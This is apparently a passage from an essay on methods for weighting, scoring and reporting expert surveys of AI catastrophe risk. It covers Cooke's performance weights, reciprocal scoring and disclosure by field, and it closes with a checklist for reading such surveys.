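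Surveys that publish only best guesses leave out much of the uncertainty. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP), found that experts' own uncertainty and the disagreement between them each accounted for roughly half of the variation in the panel's forecasts. A reader who looked only at the spread of best guesses would understate the standard deviation by about 30%.

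Cooke's method would be hard to apply to AI catastrophe because the test questions need to resemble the question being asked, and being right about next year's benchmark scores may have little to do with being right about takeover. In the 2022 tournament, short-range accuracy was almost unrelated to estimates of long-term risk, so weighting participants by accuracy would probably have changed their average estimate very little.

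Telling skilled forecasters from lucky ones also takes many questions. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, by a participant in the project that first identified superforecasters, puts the number at around 100. The tournament's 38 resolved questions may be enough to compare large groups, but not to rank individuals. The studies in Cooke's review had only about 12 test questions each. Defenders of Cooke's method can reply that a full range reveals more than a single probability, and that detecting gross overconfidence is easier than ranking good forecasters.

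Weights based on a small number of test questions can be unstable. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 test questions, eight experts received some weight for at least one choice of training questions. For seven of those eight, the weight ranged from zero to 100% depending on the choice. In an alignment survey, the final answer could come from one person in one field. A plain average would then be better for a reader who wanted to avoid relying on a single agenda.

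### Rewarding predictions of other people's answers

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes existential risk as a subject with "slow accuracy feedback". Reciprocal scoring avoids waiting for outcomes by rewarding each forecaster for predicting another team's median. The 2022 tournament used some form of it for its longest-range questions.

In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) explain why this might produce honest answers. Suppose Anna, Bob and Charlie win a prize if they all give the same estimate of how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They could win by all writing zero. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does careful research, their best chance of matching her is to do careful research too.

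In an experiment, 1,284 people forecast ten quantities, such as Covid-19 cases and oil prices, a few weeks ahead. Some could win $100 for accuracy, others could win $100 for matching a panel of superforecasters, and the rest took part in a random draw. On the main measure, the matching group was as accurate as the group rewarded for accuracy, and both were more accurate than the people in the draw. On a second measure, which used the full ranges people gave, the matching group did slightly worse than the group rewarded for accuracy.

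This is good evidence that reciprocal scoring gets people to make an effort, but it doesn't remove a bias that everyone expects. If governance researchers win money for predicting the technical researchers' median of 30%, they should write 30%, even if they think the technical researchers are badly wrong. Karger and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend forecasters with strong track records, whom nobody would expect to be biased, but alignment has no panel with a strong record of forecasting catastrophes.

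Private information is also a problem. A researcher who has seen an unpublished result does best to ignore it if the other team hasn't seen it, since it won't affect that team's answer. Karger and colleagues suggest large teams as a remedy. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding some fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But large teams don't solve the problem for facts known only inside an AI company, because the chances of finding them aren't independent and may be close to zero for everyone outside it.

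Readers can easily misunderstand the results too. LEAP's experts predicted what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI progress had been rapid, and their average answer was 23%. LEAP's researchers first described this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, then corrected it after readers objected. The two can differ, because an expert might think rapid progress has a 30% chance, and expect 90% of the panel to call it rapid if it happens and 10% if it doesn't. That expert should predict a share of 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 10% = 34%. Organisers could avoid the confusion by also asking experts for their own probability of rapid progress, without rewarding that answer.

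### Outside raters, disclosure and results by field

Outside raters don't have a stake in the field they rate, but someone still has to choose them. A commenter in *Tetlock on low AI xrisk* knew of excellent forecasters, including the group Samotsvety, whose estimates of AI risk were much higher than those of the tournament's superforecasters. An organiser who wanted a high or low estimate could probably find respectable outsiders to provide it.

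Organisers also need to combine insiders' and outsiders' answers in the same way, because a difference in method can look like a difference in skill or bias. Another commenter in that discussion argued that a well-known comparison between superforecasters and experts had not done this. The superforecasters' answers went through a sophisticated algorithm, while the experts traded in a prediction market with little activity. When both groups used prediction markets, they did about equally well.

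Disclosing each respondent's field, employer and funding would help readers choose sensible false-alarm rates for people like Maya and Leo. It wouldn't tell them how much to discount each opinion, and some readers would dismiss anyone with a declared interest. In a small field, these details could also identify anonymous respondents. If only two interpretability researchers at universities take part in a survey, their colleagues may be able to guess who said what. Broad categories would reduce this risk but would hide some differences between agendas.

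Once organisers have recorded each respondent's field, publishing results by field takes almost no extra work. Readers could then apply their own weights, calculate the own-field gap and see how many people each average is based on. They couldn't tell from this who is right, but they could see how much the headline figure depends on who answered.

| Remedy | Main use | Does it need questions that resolve soon? |
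|---|---|---|
| Weighting by tested accuracy | Giving less weight to overconfident experts | Yes |
| Rewarding predictions of others' answers | Encouraging effort on long-range questions | Only to find a panel with a good record |
| Outside raters | Checking for attachment to a field | Only to find out how accurate the outsiders are |
| Disclosing field and funding | Helping readers judge a speaker's interests | No |
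| Reporting results by field | Showing how much the average depends on who answered | No |

Organisers of alignment surveys could adopt disclosure and reporting by field now. Performance weights would be more useful for questions that will be settled sooner, such as when an AI will first pass a particular safety test, because experts can build up a track record on them before anyone relies on their judgments.

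### How to read an expert survey

1. Read the exact question. Check whether people estimated the chance of a catastrophe, the most likely cause if one happens, the value of more research, or what other people would say.
2. Find out who received the survey and who answered. One commenter in *Tetlock on low AI xrisk* noted that only 17% of the people invited to a 2022 survey of AI researchers had replied, and expected that the missing 83% would have lowered the median.
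3. Look for results by field and employer before looking at the overall average. If the organisers didn't publish them, treat the average as a description of the people who answered.
4. Calculate the average twice, once counting people equally and once counting fields equally. If the difference would change a decision, use both figures.
5. Work out the effective sample size with a low and a high correlation, such as 0.05 and 0.2. The survey probably isn't precise enough to support a conclusion that holds only if all the respondents are independent.
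6. If people rate their own field's danger higher, treat the insiders' and outsiders' figures as a range. Don't subtract the gap unless some other evidence shows which group is wrong.
7. Check whether anyone has tested these experts on similar questions, and how many questions the test included.
8. Read the reasons given by people who disagree with most of their own field, and check the arguments that don't depend on trusting them.
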